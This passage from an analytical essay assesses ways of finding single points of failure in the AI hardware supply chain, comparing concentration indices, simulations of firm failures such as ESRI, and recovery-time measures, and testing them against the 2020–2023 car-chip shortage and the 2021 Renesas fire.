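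Concentration tends to rise further upstream, but the trend is less regular than it looks. One firm supplies 86% of AI accelerators, which gives that step a score of at least 7,396, well above memory, even though memory is further upstream. Copper mining is at the far upstream end but scores only 1,206, about the same as models. The two lowest scores in the table are also proxies. The model figure comes from OpenRouter, whose customers presumably like to switch between models, so it probably makes the market look less concentrated than it is.

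### Counting by firm, by country and by location

The last column of the table matters more than it seems to. If two suppliers with shares $a$ and $b$ count as one, their contribution to the sum changes from $a^2 + b^2$ to

$$(a+b)^2 = a^2 + b^2 + 2ab,$$

which is always larger. Grouping firms by country can therefore only raise a score. Part of the slope in Akimitsu's results comes from counting models by firm and minerals by country.

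Akimitsu's own figures for models show how much the concentration score depends on whether models are counted by developer or by country. The frontier models released in 2025 score about 490 by developer, equivalent to 20 developers with equal shares. The same releases score about 4,000 by country, because 79 of the 164 models are Chinese and 68 are American. That is close to the score for high-bandwidth memory by firm. Akimitsu reports that the country score rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, though the 2026 figure rests on only 23 models.

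"By country" can also refer to either where a firm is headquartered or where production happens. *AI supply chain country report with EU and OECD* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements, such as helium or chip design, and records which ones each of 47 countries and territories takes part in. It lists the elements a country's firms supply separately from those produced on its territory. Swiss-headquartered companies have links to nine elements, but only one is produced in Switzerland. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one element supplied by its own firms and four produced on its territory, including outsourced chip assembly and testing.

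The same gap appears in the most important chips. The dominant accelerator designer is American, while 92% of leading-edge logic manufacturing is in Taiwan. A country-level HHI should therefore use whichever list fits the disruption. Liu and Turobov caution that neither link alone proves that a government controls the activity. They also count multiple firms supplying the same element as one position, so their lists show how broadly a country participates, not its share of world supply.

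### Why refineries are more concentrated than mines

Akimitsu scored several minerals at three stages, starting with reserves, meaning ore that is worth extracting at current prices.

| Mineral | HHI of reserves | HHI of mining | HHI of refining | China's share of refining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 | 48% |
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 | 93% |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 | 79% |
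| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 | 90% |

The score rises at every stage for all four. China, for example, has only 1.3% of cobalt reserves but refines 79% of the world's cobalt, so geology can't explain its share of refining.

Akimitsu attributes the concentration to economics. Nobody will finance a refinery without assured ore supplies and buyers, and an established producer can cut its prices until a newcomer fails. Refining also gets cheaper with experience, which gives the first country to build at scale a growing advantage. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal arrived. Each closure made commercial sense, but together they left almost all production in China. People created this concentration and can undo it, but an export ban can take effect in a day, years before a new refinery could be ready.

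### Why a cheap input can stop an expensive product

Gallium is a negligible part of what a chip costs, so its price hardly matters to a chipmaker. The cost-share rule behind this is short enough to derive in full, and the same quantities show how much a shortage would cost. A manufacturer picks the quantities $x_j$ that make one unit of its product as cheaply as possible at prices $p_j$:

$$C = \min_{x} \sum_j p_j x_j$$

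Suppose the price of input $i$ rises slightly. The manufacturer pays more for the amount $x_i$ it already uses, and it may also adjust its recipe. But the recipe was already the cheapest one available, so a small adjustment makes almost no difference to cost. (This is the same reason that the ground is level at the bottom of a valley.) The effect on cost is therefore just the quantity used:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial p_i} = x_i$$

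Multiplying both sides by $p_i / C$ turns this into percentages:

$$\frac{\partial \ln C}{\partial \ln p_i} = \frac{p_i x_i}{C} = \theta_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the input's share of the cost. For a large price rise and a fixed recipe, the percentage increase in cost is $\theta_i$ times the percentage increase in price. If a metal makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost, even a tenfold rise in its price adds only 0.9% to the cost of the chip.

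A shortage works the other way round. If each unit needs a fixed amount $x_i$ and the supply falls by $\Delta S$, the manufacturer makes $\Delta S / x_i$ fewer units. At a cost of $C$ each, the lost output is worth

$$C \cdot \frac{\Delta S}{x_i} = \frac{p_i \, \Delta S}{\theta_i}.$$

When the metal's cost share $\theta_i$ is 0.1%, losing a dollar's worth of it reduces chip output by $1,000. A physical shortage of a given dollar value is therefore more damaging when the cost share is smaller.

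It also gives AI companies some protection, because in a partial shortage a chipmaker can pay ten times the old price and outbid buyers for whom the metal is a major expense. The dangerous cases are therefore a near-total loss of supply and a ban on sales to particular buyers, since paying more wouldn't solve either problem.

### What natural disasters did to customers

This argument assumes that manufacturers can't work around a missing input, but they may usually find another supplier. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, tested this assumption using 41 natural disasters in the United States between 1978 and 2013, each of which caused more than $1 billion in damage.

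American listed companies must name any customer that accounts for over 10% of their sales, so the two economists could see who supplied whom. They identified suppliers headquartered in counties hit by a disaster, then compared the sales growth of those suppliers' customers with that of other firms. They excluded supplier-customer pairs headquartered within 300 miles of each other, to avoid confusing the effect of a missing delivery with storm damage at the customer's own plant.

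Customers' sales growth fell by 2 to 3 percentage points, against an average growth rate of about 10%. The fall was clearest three to four quarters after the disaster. Sales did not later rise above their normal path, so customers had lost these sales rather than just delaying them. For every dollar of sales the suppliers lost, their customers lost $2.40. The effect was absent when the disaster hit a former or future supplier, which suggests that the missing deliveries caused it.

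Barrot and Sauvagnat found that the affected suppliers' growth fell by around 4 percentage points. These suppliers accounted for only about 2.5% of their customers' costs, so if customers could easily have replaced them, the customers' growth should have fallen by about 0.1 points. If the inputs were essential and nobody had stock, it should have fallen by about 4 points. The average fall in customers' growth was between the two, somewhat closer to 4 points.

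Much of the variation in how far customers' growth fell is explained by how easily the supplier could be replaced. Growth fell by 4.3 to 5.0 points when the supplier's industry made specialised goods, but by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, when it made more standard goods. Barrot and Sauvagnat also used the supplier's research spending and patents as signs that it was hard to replace, and found smaller gaps in the same direction.

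This is good evidence for the second half of the method, the search for missing substitutes. It is weaker evidence for using HHI, because none of the three tests measures how many firms supply the input. Most of the suppliers were also small compared with their customers, unlike TSMC or ASML. In an article for VoxEU, the two economists expect similar results for other shocks to single firms, such as strikes. An export ban can cut off every supplier in a country at once, so customers would have fewer alternatives and probably larger losses.

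### Combining the steps into one index

An HHI describes one step and leaves open how a weakness there affects the whole. Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio (2025), in *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry*, try to combine the steps with O-ring theory, which the economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and the idea is that every component has to work or the product is worthless. Their index is

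$$I = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{5} (1 - V_i)^{\alpha_i}.$$

$V_i$ is the vulnerability of input $i$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1.

| Input | What the score includes | Vulnerability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Concentration of foundries and accelerator designers; Taiwan's share of leading-edge capacity | 0.854 | 0.40 |
| Energy | Growth of AI's electricity use and emissions compared with world totals; slowing efficiency gains | 0.900 | 0.30 |
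| Capital | Reliance on cloud companies' money; share of venture capital; spending and valuations compared with revenue | 0.525 | 0.15 |
| Talent | Concentration of leading researchers, publications and patents | 0.537 | 0.10 |
| Data | Benchmark reliability; training cost compared with revenue | 0.293 | 0.05 |

Pirrone and colleagues used a language model to collect data from 66 sources up to November 2025 and checked every output themselves. They report an index of 0.823, which they call extreme, and 0.549 with equal weights, though their published components give about 0.81 and 0.59. Energy has the highest vulnerability of the five. They conclude that energy is the emerging limit on the industry and that governments focus too much on chips, since companies can look for other processors but can't expand the grid by themselves.

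The energy score doesn't really support that conclusion. Half of it compares growth in AI's electricity use (15% a year) with growth in world energy production (4%), and any ratio above 1 counts as maximum vulnerability. But a small consumer can grow quickly without straining supply. Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and 15% growth on that base would take an extra 0.7% of the total each year. Another 40% of the score compares emissions in the same way, but emissions don't stop a data centre from running.

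The formula also gives strange results when an input's vulnerability reaches 1. When Pirrone and colleagues dropped the two indicators they trusted least, energy vulnerability rose to 1 and so did the whole index, which would mean an industry that can't produce anything. They take this as stronger evidence of an energy bottleneck, but it mostly shows how much the index depends on the cap. Below that extreme, the weights soften the effect of a weak input. Halving the strength of compute, $1 - V$, cuts the combined strength by only 24%, because $0.5^{0.4} = 0.76$. In a chain where compute is the scarce essential input, output would halve.

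Energy may still be a serious limit, and Akimitsu has better evidence for it. A new American power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, up from under two in 2008, and new transmission lines can take four to eight years to build. He gives no HHI for electricity, because the problem is delay rather than a dominant seller.

### Where a market begins and ends

A company's market share depends on which products the analyst counts as the same. Akimitsu argues that this is settled for his upstream markets because each is a single technical step that buyers can't avoid, though lithography is less clear-cut. ASML makes all EUV machines but competes with Nikon in older types. According to Lin, around 2021 Nikon had 9% of the market for immersion scanners, the next best machines, and 43% for a simpler type. The HHI is 10,000 for EUV, 8,362 for immersion scanners and 5,098 for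 the simpler type.

For a company that needs TSMC's newest process, the EUV figure is the right one. But the Chinese foundry SMIC reportedly made seven-nanometre chips with older immersion machines, so the immersion market also matters for a buyer who can accept slower chips. Packaging raises a similar problem. Akimitsu's figure is for CoWoS, which is TSMC's name for its own process, so a market defined that way will naturally belong to TSMC. Including rival processes would lower the score, and whether that would be more accurate depends on how quickly a chip designer could switch to them.

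Defining markets narrowly also produces many high HHI scores. One Austrian firm has 83% of the market for tools that bond and align wafers, and a German firm has 13%, which gives an HHI of about 7,060, far above the score for high-bandwidth memory. Lin also describes the production of crystal-growing furnaces as highly concentrated, but these, like wafer handlers, are fairly simple machines. An analyst who ranks steps by HHI alone would place such tools alongside the machines that are hardest to copy in the industry.

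### Shared suppliers, stocks and recovery

An HHI also doesn't account for suppliers that rivals share. TSMC, for example, makes processors for both Nvidia and Google. In 2008 Ford's chief executive told the US Senate that a competitor's collapse would threaten Ford because its supplier network overlapped by 80% with those of its domestic rivals (quoted in Barrot and Sauvagnat). The AI cloud market has the same weakness. Its HHI is equivalent to that of a market with about seven equal suppliers, but if most of them use one firm's processors, a failure at that firm affects all of those providers. They should count as one supplier for that kind of failure, just as refineries in one country count as one when the danger is an export ban.

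Switching materials can also leave buyers dependent on the same country. Battery makers can use synthetic graphite instead of mined graphite, but China's share of synthetic graphite is 91 to 94%, higher than its 78% share of graphite mining. Scoring also misses markets that nobody thought to include. Akimitsu's table, for example, has no row for helium or glass cloth, which have both run short.

Even an accurate market share doesn't show how soon a halt in supply would do harm or how long recovery would take. Advanced packaging and rare-earth processing both score exactly 8,100, yet a halt in packaging would stop the output of finished AI chips almost immediately, while rare earths go largely into magnets, and data centres that already have their equipment would keep running. Gallium and EUV lithography both score close to 10,000, but gallium production would be easier to replace. Western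 plants already refine about a third of the world's alumina, the material from which producers extract gallium, and could add equipment to recover the metal without opening new mines, whereas a company that wants to build an EUV machine has no comparable head start.

Inventories matter just as much, but the HHI doesn't measure them. If an essential input has only one supplier, the HHI is 10,000 regardless of how much buyers have stored. If that supplier shuts down for six months, a buyer with a year's supply loses no production, while a buyer with two weeks' supply loses more than five months of production.

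## The case for simulating failures

An analyst can also test a supplier's importance directly, by building a model of production, removing the supplier and calculating how much output is lost. The result, a percentage of output, is easier to act on than a betweenness of 20 or an HHI of 8,100. The model can include facts the other two methods leave out, such as which inputs a producer needs together, how much spare capacity a rival has and how long stocks would last. It can also use the arrows of a supply map to trace where a shortage would spread, and market shares to estimate how easily buyers could switch.

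Simulating failures is in principle the best way to find single points of failure, because they are defined by the output lost when they fail. But one wrong assumption about an input can make a harmless failure look disastrous, or hide a real disaster.

### Removing nodes from the ten-node network

The ten-node network from the discussion of centrality needs only a few extra facts. The packager P needs processors from F and memory from H1 and H2, which normally supply half each. Each lab gets half its computing power from each of its two clouds. If each letter stands for a node's output as a fraction of its normal level, then

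$$F = S; \quad P = \min\left(F,\; \tfrac{1}{2}H_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}H_2\right); \quad C_1 = C_2 = C_3 = P$$

$$L_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}C_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}C_2; \quad L_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}C_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}C_3$$

The first equation applies once F's existing machines have worn out. To remove a node, the analyst sets its letter to zero and calculates the two labs' remaining output.

| Node removed | Lab output lost | Betweenness | Descendants |
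|---|---|---|---|
| S (lithography) | 100% | 0 | 7 |
| F (foundry) | 100% | 6 | 6 |
| P (packaging) | 100% | 20 | 5 |
| H1 or H2 (memory) | 50% | 0 | 6 |
| C2 (cloud) | 50% | 5 | 2 |
| L1 or L2 (lab) | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| C1 or C3 (cloud) | 25% | 2.5 | 1 |

The removal test ranks S, F and P together at the top, which none of the six centrality scores did. It separates them from the memory makers because the formula for P contains both a min and a sum.

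Spare capacity is easy to add to the simulation. If H2 can raise its output by 20%, the loss from H1's failure drops from 50% to 40%. If both memory makers fail, the loss is 100%, so as a pair they are as critical as the packager, although neither would be on a list of single points of failure.

However, the knowledge that processors and memory are both essential was an input to the test rather than a result, and a simulation can only show what follows from its inputs.

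### The Economic Systemic Risk Index, step by step

*Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2021) extended this kind of test to whole economies. Its Economic Systemic Risk Index (ESRI) is the share of a network's total output lost in a simulation when one firm stops operating and no other firm fully replaces it.

The analyst first sorts each firm's inputs into essential and non-essential. Rubber is essential to a tyre factory, while consulting is not, at least in the short run. If a factory loses half its supply of an essential input, its output falls by half, however much it has of its other inputs. If it loses all of a non-essential input, its output falls only by that input's share of its purchases.

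Next comes the effect of a failing supplier on a customer. The fraction of essential input $k$ that firm $i$ can still get is

$$a_{ik} = 1 - \sum_j \sigma_j \, \Lambda_{ji} \, (1 - h_j),$$

where the sum runs over the firm's suppliers of that input. $\Lambda_{ji}$ is the fraction of the input that normally comes from supplier $j$, $h_j$ is the fraction of normal output that $j$ still produces, and $\sigma_j$ measures how hard $j$ is to replace, from 0 (easy) to 1 (impossible). The scarcest essential input then sets the firm's output, unless the shortage of non-essential inputs is worse.

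Replaceability depends on market share:

$$\sigma_j = \min\left(\frac{s_j}{\sum_l s_l h_l},\; 1\right)$$

Here $s_j$ is the supplier's normal sales, and the sum covers everyone who makes the same product, counting only what they can still make. Diem and colleagues give the example of a supplier with 10% of its market that provides half of a customer's supply and cuts production by 20%. The customer loses 10% × 50% × 20% = 1% of its output. If it couldn't switch suppliers, it would lose 10%.

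For high-bandwidth memory, the rule gives very different results for large and small suppliers. Suppose a packager buys from the three memory makers in proportion to their market shares. If a maker with 15% of the market stops, $\sigma$ is 15/85, or about 0.18, and the packager loses only 2.6% of its output. If the leader, with 57%, stops, $\sigma$ reaches its limit of 1 and the packager loses the full 57%. The rule treats any supplier with at least half the market as irreplaceable, assuming its rivals can't quickly double their output. The 2.6% estimate is probably too low for memory, because it assumes the other two makers have spare capacity. If they are already producing at full capacity, the loss is 15%.

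The shortage then moves on to the customer's customers, and so on down the chain. It also moves upstream, because a firm that has stopped producing stops buying, and each of its suppliers loses sales in proportion. The computer repeats both calculations until no firm's output changes by more than one percentage point. It takes the worse of the two results for each firm and adds up the losses, weighted by sales:

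$$ESRI_i = \sum_j \frac{s_j}{\sum_l s_l} (1 - h_j)$$

Because ESRI counts lost demand, a large buyer can have a high score even if nobody depends on it for supplies. If lab L1 closed, half the demand for chips would vanish, and the index would record lost output at the packager and the foundry, even though everyone else would find chips easier to get. An analyst looking for single points of failure should therefore count only losses that travel downstream. *ESRIcascade.jl* (Devetak and Klimek, 2026) provides software for computing the index, which has a setting for this.

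### Thirty-two Hungarian firms

Diem and colleagues used Hungarian value-added tax records of sales between firms to map the links among 91,595 firms in 2017, including the value of each link. They found that if any one of 32 firms (0.035% of the total) failed, about 23% of the network's output would be affected. For 99.8% of firms, the figure was below 1%.

The 32 firms have almost the same score because most of them depend on each other. About two-thirds form a closed group in which the failure of any one stops the rest. The others are mostly small firms that supply something critical to the group. These small suppliers would be harmless if they sold to someone else, and their customers could remove much of the danger by finding a second supplier. A list of the largest companies would miss them, because the 32 firms differ in size by a factor of up to 10,000.

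The results depend heavily on which inputs count as essential. In the main scenario, manufacturers need all their physical inputs but can manage for a while without services, and service companies have no essential inputs. The researchers also ran two extreme cases:

| Assumption | Firms affecting more than 22% of output | Firms affecting more than 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No input is essential | 0 | 32 |
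| Main scenario | 32 | 165 |
| Every input is essential | 128 | 611 |

All three rows use the same map, but the group of extremely risky firms disappears when no input is treated as essential and quadruples when every input is. The group also changes over time. Of the 32 riskiest firms in 2016, 12 had left it a year later.

An analyst can use the same model to test remedies. In *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring*, Zelbi, Ialongo and Thurner (2025) repeatedly swapped suppliers between customers in six parts of the Hungarian and Ecuadorian networks, always replacing a supplier with another in the same line of business. The average ESRI fell by 16 to 50% without any loss of production. The AI supply chain offers less room for such swaps because only one company makes EUV machines.

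### How well simpler measures predict the losses

A simulation takes a lot of work, and for ordinary Hungarian firms, size is a fairly good substitute. It accounts for about 90% of the variation in ESRI on logarithmic scales, but firms of the same size can still have scores that differ by a factor of thousands. The number of direct ties (degree, in the centrality section) adds very little. Among firms of the same size, market share and industry, those with a hundred more customers had an ESRI only about 3% higher. Diem and colleagues did not compare ESRI with betweenness or PageRank.

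In *Reconstructing Large-Scale Production Networks*, Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026) ran a broader comparison on an artificial map of the American economy with 6.46 million firms and 340 million links. They removed firms from the map and checked how well three simpler measures predicted the lost output. On their error scale, 0 means perfect prediction and 1 means no better than guessing the average for every firm.

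| Predictor | Error when buyers can mostly switch | Error when they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Number of customers | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Position of the firm's industry | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Sales did best, but all the measures did badly. Some of the error was unavoidable in the version where buyers can mostly switch, because the computer chose at random which 1% of links had no substitute, and no score based on the map could have predicted that choice. In the other version, the essential links followed a fixed rule, but the number of customers was still a poor guide.

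Electricity networks provide an older comparison. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) modelled random failures and deliberate attacks on power networks. They measured the harm by average path length, which Albert and colleagues had used for the Internet, by the loss of connections, and by the size of the blackout in a model of cascading failure. They concluded that the first two measures can be misleading because they depend only on the network's shape. The blackouts were simulated rather than observed, so the study is evidence that the methods disagree. Whether to trust the simulation depends on how well it represents the way failures spread through a grid.

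### Suppliers that fail together

An earthquake or an export ban can stop several suppliers at once, and the combined loss need not equal the sum of the separate ones. The ratio between them is the amplification factor:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{output lost when the firms fail together}}{\text{sum of the losses when each fails alone}}$$

In the ten-node network, S and F have a ratio of 100/200, or 0.5, because once one has stopped the chain, the other's failure causes no further loss. If the two memory makers each have 20% spare capacity, their ratio is 100/80, or 1.25, because each maker's failure removes the other's backup.

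Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner (2026), in *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk*, looked for such combinations in Ecuador, using 2015 tax records for 86,385 firms. They first found a group like the Hungarian one, with 64 firms, each of which would cut national output by more than 80% if it failed. They then set aside the 95 riskiest firms and searched for dangerous pairs among the rest.

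There were more than 3.6 billion pairs of firms, too many to test individually, so the researchers simulated the failure of random groups of up to 500 firms. They kept the groups whose joint loss was at least three times the sum of the separate losses, then removed firms from each group one at a time to find which ones caused the extra loss. The most extreme pair they found would reduce national output by 0.36% if the two firms failed separately and by 94% if they failed together, 257 times as much.

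One firm in that pair is a small supplier of something critical to one of the 64 high-risk firms. The other is a large firm in the same industry as the small supplier. If the small firm fails alone, its customer can buy from others in the industry. If the large firm has failed too, there isn't enough of the product left, and the high-risk firm fails, bringing down most of the economy. The two firms need not trade with each other, in which case no arrow on the map would connect them.

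Market share doesn't reliably identify these pairs. In the network around Ecuador's shrimp and fish exports, the largest cargo handler has 33% of its market, and its failure would reduce the network's output by 6.5%. The fifth-largest has about 5%, and its failure would reduce output by 0.2%. If both failed, output would fall by 35%, more than five times the sum of their separate effects. Losing the largest and second-largest would reduce output by only 6.7%, although the second-largest also has about 5% of the market. The damage depends on which customers each firm serves, which a concentration index doesn't measure.

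Extreme pairs are rare. In a random sample of two million, 0.14% had an amplification above 4, and across all pairs the average joint loss was only 0.71% higher than the sum of the two individual losses. This is reassuring if failures are random, but less so for an earthquake or an export ban, which tends to hit firms in the same place or industry that would otherwise replace each other.

### Time to recover and time to survive

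ESRI doesn't account for inventories or for how long a cascade takes. Fialkowski and colleagues point out that their cascades might take months to unfold, during which firms could find other suppliers, so the figures are best read as upper limits. The model also doesn't allow important firms to outbid others for scarce supplies, as a chipmaker could for a cheap metal.

A simpler calculation puts time back in. A node's time to recover is how long it needs to return, or how long its customers need to replace it. The customers' time to survive is how long they can keep up normal production without it. If $x$ is the fraction of output that stops once the buffer has gone, then

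$$\text{lost output} = x \cdot \max(0,\; \text{time to recover} - \text{time to survive}).$$

Suppose the packager in the ten-node network holds enough memory for six weeks, and a fire closes H1 for 20 weeks. The packager loses half its memory supply, so the stock lasts 12 weeks. It then runs at half speed for eight weeks and loses four weeks' worth of output. If both memory makers close for 20 weeks, the stock lasts only six weeks and the packager loses 14 weeks of output. That is 1.75 times the total it would lose if each maker closed on its own. Without any stock the ratio would be 1, so a buffer that protects well against one failure can make a double failure look worse by comparison.

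David Simchi-Levi, who studies supply chains at MIT, and his colleagues developed this comparison of the two times while working with the carmaker Ford. They found that the amount Ford spent at a supplier's site was a poor predictor of the damage from losing that site, which is consistent with the argument about cheap inputs.

The comparison is also more practical than ESRI, because a company can make it without knowing anything about the rest of the economy. The company asks its own suppliers how long they would need to recover and counts its own stock. The result depends on the suppliers answering honestly, however, and a supplier has a reason to understate its recovery time to a customer who might otherwise go elsewhere.

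### Evidence from real disruptions

Neither the Hungarian nor the Ecuadorian team checked its predictions against the losses from an actual failure, but there is good evidence for the general mechanism. Vasco Carvalho and colleagues found that disruption from the 2011 Japanese earthquake spread along supply chains in both directions, to the suppliers and the customers of the firms the earthquake had hit. ESRI also models disruption as spreading in both directions.

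The size of the effect is less certain. Devetak and Klimek cite an estimate by Hiroyasu Inoue and Yasuyuki Todo that losses at firms the earthquake had not damaged were 2.3% of Japan's GDP, more than 100 times the direct losses. But Inoue and Todo got that figure by running a simulation on an approximate map of Japanese firms, so it can't serve as an independent test of simulations.

The American natural disasters that Barrot and Sauvagnat studied offer a better test. The average loss to customers fell between the predictions for easily replaced inputs and for essential ones. Those two predictions correspond roughly to the extreme cases that Diem and colleagues ran for Hungary, so actual losses seem to fall between those extremes, as the main scenario assumes. This doesn't show that the scenario treats the right inputs as essential.

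The largest estimates may also be too high. It is hard to believe that any one of 64 companies could stop four-fifths of Ecuador's economy for long. Zelbi and colleagues cite evidence that about 55% of supply relationships disappear within a year. Most of those changes are presumably planned, and losing a supplier overnight is more disruptive. Still, firms that replace so many suppliers in ordinary times can probably adapt to an emergency better than they do in a model where supply relationships are fixed.

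### Working without the tax records

Only a few governments collect the data that ESRI needs, and researchers can see it only under strict confidentiality agreements. Some researchers have therefore tried to rebuild supply networks from less sensitive information. *Inferring firm-level supply chain networks with realistic systemic risk* (Fessina, Cimini and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works by checking the rebuilt networks against Ecuadorian records from 2008.

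The two best methods tested start from each firm's total sales and its purchases from each industry. One uses actual figures for these purchases, while the other estimates them from the firm's total purchases and a table of trade between industries. Both then generate many random networks that fit these totals and average the results. The resulting ESRI scores had a correlation of about 0.8 with the true scores, and both methods identified 7 of the 10 riskiest firms. The correlation was about 0.7 for a method that ignored industries and only 0.4 for one that connected almost every possible pair of firms.

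Seven out of ten is good enough for listing companies to investigate. The estimated losses are less reliable, because the methods with less information gave too many firms a very high score. Bhattathiripad and Veetil found the same bias when they made their American map less complete. Deleting every supplier that received less than 1% of a buyer's spending multiplied the average loss from the riskiest 0.1% of firms by 1.8, because the small suppliers had served as alternatives.

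In the AI supply chain, the error could easily go the other way. Such a cut-off would remove a supplier of a cheap metal among the first, even though buyers may be unable to do without that metal. The version of the model in which buyers can't switch suppliers has the same problem, because it treats a supplier as essential only if it receives at least 5% of the buyer's spending, and a gallium supplier would never receive that much.

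### An index for the AI supply chain

Devetak and Klimek list the uses of ESRI up to September 2026, which include financial stability, plans for cutting carbon emissions and the effects of changing suppliers, but nothing on AI. Computing power is not the obstacle to applying it there, because their software scores every firm in an economy of 100,000 firms in about seven minutes, a job that used to take 16 hours.

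The supply chain crosses borders, but the tax data cover only trade within a country. The Hungarian records leave out imports and exports, and the United States has no value-added tax, so it has no such records. A Taiwanese tax file might show who supplies TSMC inside Taiwan, but not what happens inside ASML or Oracle.

Standard industry codes would also give badly wrong results. ESRI normally assumes that firms with the same code make the same product and can replace each other. Processors and memory chips both fall under "manufacture of electronic components". If F, H1 and H2 had equal sales and the same code, the index would treat them as three rival suppliers of one input. If F failed, the packager would then appear to lose 1/3 × 1/2, or about 17%, of its output, when it would really lose all of it. Clouds and AI labs count as service companies, which have no essential inputs in the main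 Hungarian scenario, so the index could show a cloud keeping most of its business with no processors.

An AI version would therefore need a map of products, and someone who knows the industry would have to decide which inputs each producer can do without. *Propagation of disruptions in supply networks of essential goods* (Schueller, Diem and colleagues, 2022) does something similar for food. It maps Austria's pork supply from farms through slaughterhouses to supermarkets, with 22,938 business premises and 44,355 links, and identifies about 30 premises whose failure would cause critical shortages for a sizeable part of the population.

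The leading-edge chip industry has far fewer factories than Austria has pig farms, so a map of it could be smaller. But Austrian pork production mostly needs one main input at each stage, while a chip factory needs many that can't replace one another. The slowest part would probably be getting companies in several countries to disclose how much gas and how many wafers and spare parts they keep in stock.

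## Did the measures predict the car-chip shortages?

The AI industry is young and has had few serious supply failures to check the three methods against. Carmakers have had more. They ran short of chips from 2020 to 2023, and again in late 2025, when Nexperia, a supplier of very simple chips, could no longer export from its main packaging plant. Many of the missing parts were cheap and used old technology, so the two shortages are a good test of whether any measure would have led an analyst to those parts.

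### How to test a measure against a real failure

The comparison needs four facts about each case:

- how the node scored on centrality and concentration before it failed
- whether a published list had named it as critical
- how much output its customers lost, and for how long
- which buffer or substitute limited the loss

The scores have to date from before the failure, because an analyst who knows which supplier failed can always define a market narrow enough that the supplier held 100% of it.

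Even a careful set of cases has a selection problem, because people record failures but not the critical nodes that never fail. Suppose a measure flags 20 suppliers, and over ten years five suppliers fail badly, including two of the flagged ones. The record shows that the measure missed three of the five failures. It doesn't show whether the other 18 flagged suppliers would have caused serious harm if they had stopped, because none of them did. ASML would probably be among those 18. A factory fire that delays no customers also gets little attention, so the record makes failures look more harmful than they usually are.

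Rolf, Inoue and Lang (2026) acknowledge in *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* that only observed disruptions can show whether the suppliers their car-industry model rates as critical really are. Barrot and Sauvagnat partly got around this limit by choosing suppliers according to where disasters struck, regardless of how much harm followed.

### A shortage that began without a failed supplier

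Car sales collapsed in the spring of 2020, and carmakers cancelled chip orders. Chipmakers moved the capacity to the booming consumer electronics market, as Autovista24's *Semiconductor factory fire in Japan adds to global shortage* (2021) described. Car sales recovered sooner than carmakers had expected, and by then other buyers had taken their place in the queue.

Chip factories had almost no spare capacity to make up for the mistake. They ran at over 90% of capacity from the second quarter of 2020 through 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*, which drew on answers from more than 150 companies. The worst shortages were in older kinds of chip, including the microcontrollers that run things like window motors. These were made on processes of 40 to 250 nanometres, many generations behind those used for AI processors.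 Even before 2020, manufacturers had struggled to buy equipment for making older chips. New factories take years to build, so the record investment of 2021 couldn't help quickly.

According to S&P Global Mobility's *Is the automotive industry facing another chip crisis?*, buyers then made the 2021 shortage worse by ordering more chips than they needed. Chipmakers could not easily tell real demand from duplicate orders, and the Department of Commerce found that buyers didn't always know where their chips came from. Meanwhile the typical buyer's stock of the hardest-to-find chips fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to under five. Electronic Design's *U.S. Warns Chip Shortage to Last Into Late 2022 as Inventories Dip* says this figure covers 160 components, so it doesn't describe chips in general. With so little in stock, a two-week closure at a factory in Asia could stop an assembly line in America.

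Carmakers built nearly 8 million fewer vehicles in 2021 than expected, and some analysts put the lost revenue at over $210 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Raimondo Announces Results of Request for Information on Semiconductor Supply Chain*. That is about $26,000 per vehicle. The lost production was roughly a tenth of a normal year's output, and the shortage did not fully end until 2023.

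None of the three methods describes this kind of event well. Each estimates what happens when a node disappears, but here the factories were producing more than ever, and the missing capacity had gone to other customers.

### The Renesas fire

One node did fail during the shortage. On 19 March 2021, a plating machine caught fire at the Naka factory of Renesas, a Japanese company with about 30% of the world market for car microcontrollers. The fire burned 11 machines, around 2% of those in the building, and about 5% of one floor's clean room, according to Renesas' *Notice Regarding the Semiconductor Manufacturing Factory (Naka Factory) Fire (Summary of Updates)* (2021). The whole building still stopped production, because a chip has to pass through every step and the smoke and damaged utilities affected the rest of the line.

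Renesas restarted production on 17 April, within the month it had hoped for, but at less than 10% of capacity. By then it had counted 23 affected machines, and in *UPDATE 6* (2021) it set the end of May as its target for full production. It reached full production on 24 June, 97 days after the fire. Chips take weeks to pass through a factory, so in *UPDATE 10* (2021) Renesas expected shipments to return to normal only in the third week of July, four months after the fire.

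About two-thirds of the line's products could be made elsewhere, which would have been a good safety margin in an ordinary year. But in March 2021 other factories did not have enough spare capacity to take on all the work at once, so these substitutes were of little use.

It is unclear how many cars went unbuilt because of the fire alone. Reuters' *Global auto recovery to take more hits from Japan chip plant fire* reported that the data firm IHS Markit had raised its estimate of first-quarter production disruption from 1 million vehicles to nearly 1.3 million, citing the fire and severe weather in the United States. But Renesas expected customers to see smaller shipments only about a month after the fire, so most of that increase probably had other causes. Kwon and Lee's *Global Car Production Volume Down 7% in Q2* reported that the bank Nomura forecast 1.6 million fewer vehicles in the second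 quarter, but that figure seems to include the wider shortage.

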